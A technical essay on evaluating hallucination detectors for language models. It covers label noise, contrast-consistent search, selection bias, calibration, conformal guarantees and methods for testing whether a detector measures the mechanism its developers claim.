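Label errors that are unrelated to a detector's score pull its AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 0.90, and 10% of the answers in each labelled group belong in the other group. In 81% of the pairs that AUROC compares, both labels are right, and the detector ranks 90% of these correctly. In 1% both labels are wrong, so the detector appears to succeed only when it fails, which is 10% of the time. In the other 18%, both answers are really correct or both are really hallucinated, and the detector is as likely to rank one higher as the other. The measured AUROC is

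$$0.81\times 0.90+0.01\times 0.10+0.18\times 0.50=0.82$$

More generally, if a share $e_h$ of the answers labelled hallucinated and a share $e_c$ of those labelled correct are in the wrong group, then

$$\text{measured AUROC}=0.5+(1-e_h-e_c)(\text{true AUROC}-0.5)$$

The loss can be much greater when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and a marking rule mislabels 10% of the hallucinated answers and 10% of the correct ones. It labels 90 hallucinated answers and 90 correct ones as hallucinated, so half of that group is mislabelled. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would then score about 0.70 against these labels.

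Label errors can also raise an AUROC if they correlate with the score. For example, suppose a test set has 200 long answers and 800 short ones, and half of each group is wrong. A detector that simply gives long answers a higher score has an AUROC of 0.5. If the marking rule counts every long answer as wrong, the AUROC rises to 0.67, although neither the answers nor the detector has changed.

ROUGE-L makes this kind of error. Janiak and colleagues found that it consistently scored Mistral's responses of more than 100 tokens below 0.3, whether or not they were accurate. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it would get credit for flagging long answers that ROUGE-L had mislabelled. In another test, they repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which leaves the facts unchanged. After four repetitions, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.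 Length doesn't explain every gap this simply, since perplexity had the largest fall on Mistral's answers but correlated negatively with their length.

Length also predicts errors when the judge supplies the labels. With example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers may really be longer, but the labels could again be partly responsible, because they count refusals as hallucinations and an apologetic refusal is usually longer than an answer that only gives a name.

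If the training and test labels have the same faults, a probe can learn those faults and score higher as a result. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a Mistral 7B judge's verdicts, which no person had checked. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.86 on test data labelled by the same pipeline, so that figure measures how well the probe predicts the judge. If the judge tends to reject true answers about obscure subjects, a probe that does the same will look accurate.

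### Hidden supervision in label-free methods

Several detectors can be fitted without correctness labels, but their designers may still use labels for other choices, such as HaloScope's layer and cut-off. Labels are needed to show that spilled energy works better with the smallest token value than with the largest. They can also settle a score's sign, which determines whether a high value means "true" or "false".

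*Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) describes its detector, IRIS, as fully unsupervised. IRIS prompts Llama 3.1 8B to reason about whether a statement is correct and to state its confidence as a number. A small neural network then learns to predict this number, instead of a correctness label, from the hidden state at the end of the reasoning.

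IRIS was 90% accurate on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, and 71% and 68% accurate on two sets of mostly model-written text. The same network trained on correctness labels reached 91%, 77% and 78%. Labels therefore added about one point on the simple statements, and about six and ten points on the other two sets. One likely reason for the larger gaps is that Llama's confident mistakes become misleading training targets. If Llama assigns high confidence to the false statement that Obama was born in Chicago, IRIS is trained to classify it as true.

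The design still used labels. Srey and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than a score based on token probabilities, but they had to know which statements were true to show this. They also found that the best layer varied between datasets, so choosing the best layer for new data requires labels from that data.

A threshold can contain a hidden assumption about how common errors are. When Srey and colleagues evaluated uncertainty-based detectors, they classed every statement that scored above the dataset's median as false. This is reasonable if about half the statements are false. If only 10% are, even a detector with a perfect ranking would raise four false alarms for every error it caught.

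### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) try to avoid labels by using logic. Their well-known method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), looks for a direction in a model's hidden states along which a statement and its negation have opposite values.

CCS starts from yes-or-no questions. It turns "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and takes the model's hidden state for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. Finally, it trains a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

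$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 also have a loss of 0.01, so the loss can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and kept whichever was more accurate on the test set. This raises the measured accuracy only slightly, since a probe that guesses at random on 400 test questions would average about 52% instead of 50%. But the choice is essential when the probe is used, because choosing the wrong end makes every correct answer wrong. Burns and colleagues also describe a way to identify the right end without labels, in principle, using statements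 joined with "and".

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment that made them choose each option equally often. That adjustment relies on balanced datasets, and Burns and colleagues used the labels to balance them. A logistic regression trained on correctness labels was right 83.7% of the time.

Prompts that began with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the hidden states still contained information about the right answers when the output didn't reflect it. Most of the other models weren't misled by these prompts, so this evidence comes from one model.

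### What CCS finds

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, show that truth is not the only feature that satisfies the CCS loss. (Sebastian Farquhar was also the first author of the semantic entropy paper.) Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. Let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with

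$$p^+=h,\qquad p^-=1-h$$

The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. By this measure, a probe for even numbers of words is as good as a perfect probe for truth. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute from the hidden states whether the number of words is even.

Experiments show that training sometimes finds the wrong feature. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts that asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of its 50 probes, which differed only in their starting weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, and CCS predicted her opinion instead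 of the review's sentiment. Two simpler label-free methods, which don't use the consistency loss, made the same mistakes.

The distractions were artificial, and CCS classified the reviews well without them. In a model tuned to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. The experiments therefore show that CCS can find the wrong feature, not that it usually does. But without labels, a user can't tell whether this has happened. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the hidden states, which may not be what the model knows.

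Changes to the method have not removed the problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", which is the most prominent, but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested newer methods on LIAR, a dataset with labels for both factual correctness and political leaning. Even with a prompt about correctness, the predictions of all but one method agreed more with the political labels than with the correctness labels.

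The feature researchers want also has to be prominent enough for a label-free method to find. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers secretly preferred poems that mention the sun but asked only which of two poems was better. Their label-free method did no better than guessing. The test was impossible by design, but it shows that labels are hard to replace because, without them, nothing in the data indicates which distinction the researchers want.

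### Can a detector learn from true statements alone?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask a related question about labels for false statements. They write K for the set of true statements and G for the set of statements a language model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. The detector has a list of candidate sets, one of which is K. It receives true statements one at a time, can check whether any given statement is in G, and guesses after each step whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

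They prove that this is possible exactly when a learner could identify K itself from the same true statements. A condition Dana Angluin published in 1980 determines when a learner can do that, and few collections of candidates meet it.

To see the difficulty, number all the statements and suppose that either every one of them is true or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The language model can produce them all. The detector sees statement 1 again and again. In case nothing else is true, it must eventually guess that the model hallucinates. Statement 2 then appears and repeats until the detector makes the same guess again, followed by statement 3, and so on. If this goes on forever, every statement is true and the model never hallucinates, but the detector has been wrong infinitely often. (The paper gives a different example, in which the candidates are the multiples of 1, of 2, of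 3 and so on. That example is mistaken, because the smallest number seen so far eventually identifies the right set.)

If the detector also receives every false statement, labelled as false, it can always succeed. It checks each false statement and reports a hallucination once it finds one the model can produce. There is no limit on how long this may take.

The theorem has less bearing on actual detectors than the paper's title suggests. It concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, whereas a detector must judge particular answers. It also requires eventual certainty, though a detector with a 10% error rate can be useful. It assumes error-free labels and no prompts. Most importantly, Karbasi and colleagues give their detector no access to hidden states, so the theorem doesn't rule out an internal signal that makes labelled errors unnecessary. It does show that true examples alone can be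 compatible with many boundaries between true and false.

### Choosing and testing a detector

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each of 32 layers with ten different settings, scores all 320 probes on the same test set, and reports the best. That probe probably did well partly by luck, so its AUROC will tend to be lower on new data. This *selection bias* also affects label-free detectors if researchers use test labels to choose among versions.

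Researchers can divide their labelled data into four parts. They use the training set to fit the probe's weights and the validation set to choose its layer, sign and settings. They use the calibration set to turn scores into probabilities or choose a threshold, and save the test set for measuring the final detector. All the answers to one question should go in the same part, because a probe that has memorised a question could otherwise recognise it in the test set.

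Scores on training data can badly overstate how well a detector works on new data. Salehmohamed and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95 for their five probes on a pool that included the training data, and 0.74 to 0.86 on a separate test set. The probe that scored 0.95 on the pool scored 0.74 on the test set, the lowest of the five.

The selection bias depends on the size of the test set and the number of versions. If a researcher scored 944 independent, worthless detectors on 100 wrong and 100 right answers, the best would have an AUROC of about 0.63. On a test set like RAGTruth's, which has 2,700 responses, 34.9% of them hallucinated, the best would have an AUROC of about 0.54.

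Rathmayr and colleagues disclose that they scored about 944 configurations of their observer-based probes, alone and in combination with other detectors, on RAGTruth's test set. They chose the layer using only training data, but they used test results to decide how far to compress the hidden states and how much weight to give the probe when averaging its score with that of LettuceDetect-large. The best average reached an AUROC of 0.924.

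To estimate the bias, they took 84 combinations of weight and observer model, picked the best on a random half of the test set, and scored it on the other half. Across 400 such splits, the first half overestimated AUROC by only 0.002 on average, and F1, which depends on the threshold, by 0.007. Using the chosen weight instead of equal weights raised AUROC from 0.9236 to 0.9240 and F1 from 0.804 to 0.820.

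Selection bias therefore explains almost none of the AUROC, but this estimate covers only 84 of the roughly 944 configurations. Both halves also come from RAGTruth, whose annotators followed one set of rules for the training and test responses. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show whether a probe has learned what the source supports or what these annotators tended to mark.

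### From scores to probabilities

A detector's scores are calibrated if, among outputs with a score of 0.8, about 80% are hallucinated. To measure how far they depart from this, researchers sort outputs into groups with similar scores and compute the *expected calibration error*:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{share hallucinated}_m-\text{average score}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of outputs in group m, and N is the total. Suppose 60 outputs have a score of 0.2 and 15 of them are hallucinated, while 40 have a score of 0.8 and 24 are hallucinated. The hallucination rates are 0.25 and 0.60, so the gaps are 0.05 and 0.20, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11.

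Researchers can often reduce the error by rescaling the scores. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the probe's output by a number T before the function σ turns it into a probability. Researchers choose T using the calibration set. If T is 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. Rescaling makes the scores easier to interpret, but it keeps them in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change and the detector gets no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

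Good calibration doesn't require any ability to separate hallucinated outputs from the rest. If 35% of outputs are hallucinated, a rule that gives every output a score of 0.35 has a calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. The two measures can also rank probes differently. In Salehmohamed and colleagues' cross-validation, the probe with the highest AUROC, 0.85, had a calibration error of 0.17, while one with an AUROC of 0.83 had an error of 0.12.

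Rathmayr and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.073 to 0.088 for their probes on RAGTruth's full test set, and up to 0.121 on a single task. Some of this error may come from how they trained the probes. They gave responses with and without hallucinations equal total weight, so the probes learned probabilities for a dataset in which half the responses are hallucinated, while only about a third were in the test set.

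### When hallucinations are rare

A detector's alarms become less reliable as hallucinations become rarer, even if the detector works as well as before. Take a detector that catches 80% of hallucinated answers and clears 90% of correct ones. If 350 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, it flags 280 of them, along with 65 of the 650 correct answers. It is right in 280 of 345 alarms, or 81%. If only 100 answers are hallucinated, it flags 80 of them and 90 correct ones, so it is right in 47% of its alarms. With a base rate of π,

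$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

A detector can have the same AUROC on a model that is often wrong as on one that is rarely wrong, because AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of wrong answers. A benchmark in which a third of the answers are wrong can therefore make a detector look more useful than it will be with a model that makes fewer errors.

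Rathmayr and colleagues' results show a similar effect. At the default threshold of 0.5, their best probe had an F1 of 0.763 on the whole test set. On responses by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, of which about 10% were hallucinated, F1 fell to about 0.40. The low base rate explains only part of this drop, since the probe's AUROC was also lower for these two models, at 0.81 and 0.82.

Calibrated probabilities go wrong for the same reason. Suppose a detector is calibrated on data with a base rate of 35%, and an answer gets a score of 0.80. The odds of a hallucination are 4 to 1, up from 0.54 to 1 before the score, so the score has raised the odds by a factor of 7.4. With a base rate of 10%, the odds start at 0.11 to 1, and the same factor raises them to 0.83 to 1. The probability should then be 0.45 instead of 0.80.

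This correction assumes that only the proportion of right and wrong answers has changed. If the type of wrong answer has also changed, for example from guesses to mostly associated hallucinations, the wrong answers' scores may have a different distribution. Correcting the probabilities then requires new labelled data as well as the new base rate.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

*Conformal* methods provide a guarantee about a detector's error rate without assuming that its scores have any particular distribution. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use one to limit false alarms. They collect a calibration set of n questions that the model answers correctly and compute a score for each. For a new question with score t, the *conformal p-value* is

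$$q=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores at or above }t}{1+n}$$

If the calibration set has 99 questions and three of them score at least as high as the new question, q is 0.04. A researcher who accepts false alarms on 5% of correctly answered questions would flag the new question, because 0.04 is below 0.05.

The guarantee rests on an argument about ranks. Suppose the model answers the new question correctly, and the question is *exchangeable* with the calibration questions, which means that every ordering of all 100 questions, including the new one, is equally likely. Leaving ties aside, its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top five. This holds however well or badly the score detects hallucinations.

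Li and colleagues combine several scores. Using more scores gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm, so they set stricter limits. With two scores and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the method flags a question if one p-value is at most 0.033 or both are at most 0.067, apart from a small extra margin. They rely on an earlier theorem that bounds the false-alarm rate for almost every calibration set one might draw, provided the set is large enough.

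The guarantee doesn't limit missed hallucinations. A score drawn at random would satisfy it and catch only about 5% of errors. Calibrating on wrongly answered questions instead would limit the misses but not the false alarms. The guarantee also doesn't determine what share of alarms are right. In the example with a base rate of 10%, the detector raised false alarms on only 10% of correct answers, and most of its alarms were still false.

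The false-alarm rate is also an average over correctly answered questions, so it can be much higher for some groups of questions than for others. A detector could raise false alarms on 1% of correct answers about famous people and 21% of those about obscure ones. If four fifths of the correctly answered questions concern famous people, the overall rate is still the guaranteed 5%. If users then ask mostly about obscure people, the new questions are not exchangeable with the calibration set, and the guarantee no longer holds.

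Faulty labels also weaken the guarantee. Li and colleagues sample 20 answers to each calibration question and count the question as correctly answered if at least 18 have a ROUGE-L score of 0.3 or more. This test leaves out questions that the model answers correctly but at length, so the guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover them.

### Why calibration doesn't reveal a mechanism

A detector that stays calibrated on new questions of the same kind supports the prediction claim. Its users know how often to expect an error at each score, and can use a conformal threshold to limit one type of mistake, even if they don't know why the score works.

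Wikipedia page views detected unassociated hallucinations almost as well as Cheang and colleagues' probes did. A researcher could group people by page views, measure the model's error rate for each group, and use that rate as the score. If 70% of answers about people with very few views are wrong, each such answer gets a score of 0.7. These scores would be calibrated on similar questions, and the conformal guarantee would apply to them. But page views aren't part of the model, so they can't be the process that produces its errors. The same steps would calibrate a probe on hidden states, whether it tracked guessing, obscurity or the length of the answer.

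More labels of the same kind don't solve the problem, because they mark both a guess and a false association as wrong. If two features always occur together in the labelled data, no number of correct labels can show which one the probe uses. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes such a case for truth probes. When researchers fit a probe only on examples where the true answer is also the one the prompt prescribes, the labels can't distinguish the two. The probe may then fail when they differ, even though a linear probe could still recover the truth from the hidden states.

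## How can a claimed mechanism be tested when no example is labelled with its mechanism?

Suppose a developer claims that a detector detects "missing knowledge" and reports an AUROC of 0.81. That figure was calculated using labels for whether each answer was correct, not whether the model lacked the fact. It is evidence that the detector's score predicts errors, but not that the score measures missing knowledge.

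Researchers in other fields have had to test measures of things they couldn't observe directly, such as past infections in cattle, or temperature before anyone had a trustworthy thermometer. Several of their methods carry over to detectors. These methods can refute some claims about mechanism, but no single method can confirm one.

### A high score from a single process

Imagine that every answer gets a score x, drawn from one normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that the answer is wrong rises smoothly with the score:

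$$P(\text{wrong}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.5x}}$$

In this example, a single process produces all the answers, and it fails more often as the score x increases. Answers are wrong 18% of the time when x is −1, 50% when x is 0, and 82% when x is 1, and x predicts errors with an AUROC of about 0.81. The score could reflect, for example, how rarely a fact appeared in the training data.

A plot that shows right and wrong answers separately would still have two humps, one centred near −0.5 and the other near 0.5, because the labels split a single population into two groups.

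Now suppose there are two processes, one that produces all the right answers and another that produces all the wrong ones. Their scores follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means 1.24 apart, and both kinds of answer are equally common. The AUROC is again 0.81. The chance of error follows the same type of curve, with 1.46 in place of 1.5 once the scores are rescaled to the same overall spread. A histogram of all the scores also has a single peak, because two such curves form two peaks only if their means are more than 2 standard deviations apart. We would therefore expect an AUROC of 0.81 and a well-calibrated score with or without a second process.

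### Two groups or a continuum

A *mixture model* describes the scores as a blend of several distributions. Researchers fit it with one distribution, then with two, and check whether the second improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. The result depends on the scale of the scores, even when two scales rank the answers identically. For example, if the logarithm of perplexity follows one normal curve, perplexity itself has a long upper tail, and a mixture of normal curves will need at least two to fit it.

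Groups found this way may also be different levels of a single quantity. In *Probing the overarching continuum theory*, researchers clustered children with autism or ADHD and noticed that the clusters seemed to differ in severity, so they added a *taxometric* analysis, a method from psychology for deciding whether people fall into distinct categories or along a continuum.

One taxometric procedure, MAMBAC, needs two measures. It ranks the cases by the first measure, cuts the ranking at some point, and subtracts the average of the second measure below the cut from the average above it, then repeats this at other cuts. Suppose the measures are two detectors, and the answers form two equal groups that the first detector separates perfectly and the second scores 0 and 1. The difference is 1 for a cut in the middle and 0.67 for a cut a quarter of the way up, so it peaks at the middle. If the second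 score instead rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the ranking, the difference is 0.5 wherever the cut falls.

Real curves are less tidy, so researchers simulate data with and without categories, keeping features such as skewness the same as in the real data. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys* gives the usual index for comparing them:

$$\text{CCFI}=\frac{\text{Fit}_{\text{dim}}}{\text{Fit}_{\text{dim}}+\text{Fit}_{\text{cat}}}$$

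Each "Fit" is the typical distance between the real curve and a simulated one, so a smaller value means a closer match. If the real curve is 0.03 from the simulation without categories and 0.01 from the one with them, the index is 0.75, which favours categories. *Dimensional psychotic experiences in adolescence* treats values between 0.4 and 0.6 as inconclusive. Different procedures can also disagree on the same data. *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis*, a study of children's mental models, obtained 0.571, 0.440 and 0.619 from three procedures and called the result ambiguous.

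The same study lists requirements that may be hard for hallucination detectors to meet. Each measure should separate the suspected groups by at least 1.25 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81 if scores are normally distributed within each group. Cheang and colleagues' best LLaMA probe separated associated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.69, or about 0.7 standard deviations. The measures should also have a correlation of no more than 0.30 within each group, and the correlation between two probes on the same hidden states could easily be higher.

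The choice of questions can also create categories. Gao and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. If knowledge varies smoothly, this filter removes the middle of the range and leaves two groups. A taxometric test therefore needs unfiltered answers.

Clear evidence of a continuum would count against a regime claim that describes two sharply separate states, but not against a mechanism that operates by degrees. Evidence of two groups wouldn't show what distinguishes them, because the split could be between famous and obscure people, or between two question formats.

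### Agreement among measures

In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to validate a test when there is no accepted standard for what it measures. Their approach, *construct validity*, starts with a theory that links the hidden quality to observations. A test of anxiety, for example, should give higher scores before an exam than after it, and should correlate more with other tests of anxiety than with tests of vocabulary. If one of these predictions fails, the test may not measure anxiety, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed.

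A detector of missing knowledge should similarly agree with other signs of missing knowledge, such as answers that vary from one attempt to the next. Agreement alone is weak evidence, because two measures that each correlate at 0.8 with how obscure a person is will correlate with each other at 0.64 even if they have nothing else in common. Researchers can check whether obscurity explains the agreement by comparing the measures among people with similar Wikipedia page views. They should also look at wrong answers alone, since any two scores that predict errors will tend to agree when right and wrong answers are mixed.

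Disagreement between detectors can be more informative. Kim and colleagues found that detectors based on wording, on repeated answers and on internal activity differ in which errors they handle best, which counts against the idea that they all measure one quantity called hallucination. Their rewording test also provides a one-sided check, because trying more rewordings can turn a persistent error into a recoverable one but never the reverse. The share of persistent errors is therefore an upper limit on how often prompting can't elicit the answer. If a "missing knowledge" detector gives high scores to errors that rewording corrects, and lucky guesses can't explain the corrections, then the model had the knowledge.

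In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes a harder version of this problem in physics. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, physicists had to measure its temperature with a thermometer they already trusted. Comparing thermometers filled with different liquids didn't help, because an alcohol thermometer read about 44 degrees when a mercury one read 50, and nobody could tell which was right.

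In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when they differed in details that shouldn't matter. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so Regnault preferred air thermometers. He could reject an instrument for inconsistency without knowing the true temperature, although consistency didn't prove that air expands evenly.

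Researchers could test a detector in the same way by fitting it several times, changing only the training questions or the random seed, and comparing the scores that the versions give to the same new answers. If versions fitted on law and on medicine rank the answers differently, they aren't measuring the same quantity. Agreement between versions would prove much less, because a detector that only counted the words in each answer would give the same scores every time.

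### Estimating error rates without a reference

Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published a method in 1980 for finding the error rates of two medical tests when nobody knows which patients have the disease. The method treats the true status as a *latent class*, a group that researchers infer from the pattern of test results. Researchers could try applying it to detectors, with "the model lacks the fact" in place of the disease.

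For each test, there are two unknowns: its sensitivity Se (the share of cases it catches) and its specificity Sp (the share of non-cases it clears). Each population also has an unknown prevalence p. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the chance that both tests are positive as

$$P(+,+)=Se_1Se_2\,p+(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)(1-p)$$

With sensitivities of 0.8 and 0.7, specificities of 0.9 and a prevalence of 0.3, the chance that both tests are positive is 0.175. Similar formulas give the chances of the other three combinations.

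With two tests and one population, there are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and one prevalence. The shares of the four possible result combinations must add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent figures, too few to determine five unknowns. A second population adds one unknown, its prevalence, and three figures, making six of each, so the equations can have a solution. They also have a second solution, with cases and non-cases swapped, which researchers have to rule out by assuming that the tests are better than chance. Contrast-consistent search leaves a similar choice open.

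The calculation rests on three assumptions: the prevalence differs between the populations, the tests work equally well in both, and the tests are independent once the true status is known. Independence means that, among true cases, a miss by one test doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. There is already evidence that hallucination detectors transfer poorly between subjects, which casts doubt on the second assumption.

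Two detectors that read the same activations will usually violate the third assumption. Suppose two probes both measure the length of the answer, and flag the same 60% of legal answers and the same 20% of trivia answers. The equations then have a solution in which both probes are perfect and the model lacks the relevant knowledge for 60% of the legal questions and 20% of the trivia questions. Adding more populations wouldn't expose the mistake, because two probes that always agree fit this solution in every population. Allowing the probes to depend on each other adds two unknowns, one for questions where the model lacks the knowledge and one for questions where it has it, which makes eight unknowns with only six figures to estimate them from.

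Medical statisticians know this problem well. *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* warns that independence may be unrealistic when two tests rely on a similar biological phenomenon. In *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, Bronsvoort, Toft and colleagues (2006) applied latent-class analysis to three tests that detect antibodies to the same viral proteins in cattle. They estimated one test's sensitivity at 97%, compared with 71% when they had earlier judged it against a conventional reference test.

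The test hadn't improved. The reference test detects antibodies that can last for years, whereas the three newer tests detect antibodies that seem to last 6 to 12 months. The latent class therefore described more recent exposure. Bronsvoort and colleagues write that disease in such an analysis is essentially "whatever the tests agreed upon". The latent class for a set of hidden-state probes could likewise reflect an unfamiliar name, a long answer or an unusual prompt instead of the claimed mechanism.

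The method's estimates can be rough. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applied it to two classifiers of breast tumours whose true classes were known. Three of the four estimated error rates were within about 0.03 of the actual values, but the fourth was 0.31 when the actual value was 0.21.

The method would be more credible if it used tests that fail for different reasons, such as a hidden-state probe and a search of the training text. Their errors could still be related. For example, a famous person's birthplace is both easier to find in the text and easier for a model to learn.

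### Cases with a known cause

Researchers can avoid much of the work of inferring what caused a hallucination by creating the cause themselves. The simplest method is to ask about invented people, as Ferrando and colleagues did with the made-up name Wilson Brown. The model has no information about these people, so any birthplace it gives confidently is a guess. But invented names are also unfamiliar, so a detector that responds to unfamiliar names would look the same in this test as one that detects missing knowledge.

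Fine-tuning provides another kind of error. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by how reliably Google's PaLM 2-S answered them. For each question, they used ten prompts with different worked examples, and took the most probable answer and 16 random samples from each prompt. If none of these answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They then trained the model further on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

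The model learned unknown facts slowly, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it learned them. Accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional tenth of the training set made up of unknown facts the model had learned. The loss was much larger when the model was trained only on unknown facts until it had memorised them all. It then correctly answered 56% of test questions of the kind that was originally easiest for it, compared with 98% after the same amount of training on well-known facts.

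Those new errors don't come from facts that the model never learned. However, the training may have erased what it knew, in which case the knowledge is missing after all. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used a design that helps with this question. They invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study, and divided them into three sets:

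- The *known* people appeared in an initial round of training and again in fine-tuning.
- The *unknown* people appeared only in fine-tuning.
- The *test* people appeared only in the initial round.

Dang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B as their main model. When they replaced all the known facts of one type, such as fields of study, with unknown ones, its accuracy on the same type of question about the test people fell by more than half. Adding a small number of known facts late in fine-tuning prevented much of this damage. Those facts were about other people, so they couldn't have retaught the model the test people's details. This suggests that many of those details had remained in the weights.

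A detector of missing knowledge should therefore give many of these errors low scores, since the model still has the facts, while a detector of weak reliance on the name might give them high scores. Dang and colleagues found that training on unknown facts reduced the model's attention to people's names, and that larger reductions went with more errors. The two explanations predict opposite scores even though all these answers have the same correctness label.

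Models with public training data, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, make a similar comparison possible for real people. A researcher can search the training text for names that never appear and for names that appear without a birthplace. A search for exact words can miss a paraphrase. Even so, a fact's absence from the text is better evidence that the model doesn't know it than its presence is that the model does, because the model may not learn a fact that appears only once.

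A detector could pass every test on invented people and still fail on real ones. Gekhman and colleagues chose real facts because they were concerned that invented ones might behave differently. A fact learned in a short, late round of training may also be stored differently from one that appeared many times in the model's original training.

### Interventions that separate errors

Intervening on a claimed mechanism should change what that mechanism is supposed to control, which isn't always accuracy. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Probes detected hallucinations better than chance in the models above 1 billion parameters, but steering hidden states along the probe's direction didn't produce factual answers in any of the seven. That counts against the idea that the direction controls whether answers are true. It is little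 evidence about missing knowledge, because steering can't supply a birthday that the model never learned. An internal signal of missing knowledge could still control whether the model declines to answer.

The most informative result would be what neuropsychologists call a *double dissociation*, in which one intervention changes guesses but not errors from false associations, and another does the reverse. If only one intervention has a selective effect, the errors it changes may just be easier to change.

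Cheang and colleagues' refusal training showed one half of a double dissociation clearly and the other half barely. Training on unassociated hallucinations mainly affected prompts of that type. For the other half, training on associated hallucinations should have mainly affected associated prompts, but it produced refusals on 33% of them and 23.5% of unassociated prompts, a gap of only 19 prompts out of 200.

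The controls need to match the intervention closely. Pushing hidden states the same distance in a random direction shows how much damage any push of that size does. A direction that tracks obscurity is a stricter control, because it could also predict errors. For neurons, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* proposes comparing the selected neurons with others whose activity is strongly correlated with theirs, but leaves that test to later work. Researchers should also keep the pushed hidden states within their normal range and check that the model can still do unrelated tasks.

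### Predictions fixed in advance

When a prediction fails, researchers can usually blame the choice of layer, unusual new questions or noisy labels. These excuses are harder to make if researchers publish the layer, the sign, the exclusions and the expected result before collecting the data.

Researchers can't simply move a probe's weights to another model, because the same position in the hidden state has a different meaning there. They can, however, use the same procedure across models to choose the training questions, the layer and the type of classifier. If they have to adjust the procedure for every new model, its success supports only a separate prediction claim for each model.

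Good predictions include cases where the detector should fail. If a score measures missing knowledge, it shouldn't detect the error when a model is asked what a document states but answers from memory instead. A detector that also catches those errors may be more useful, but it is measuring something other than what its developer claims.

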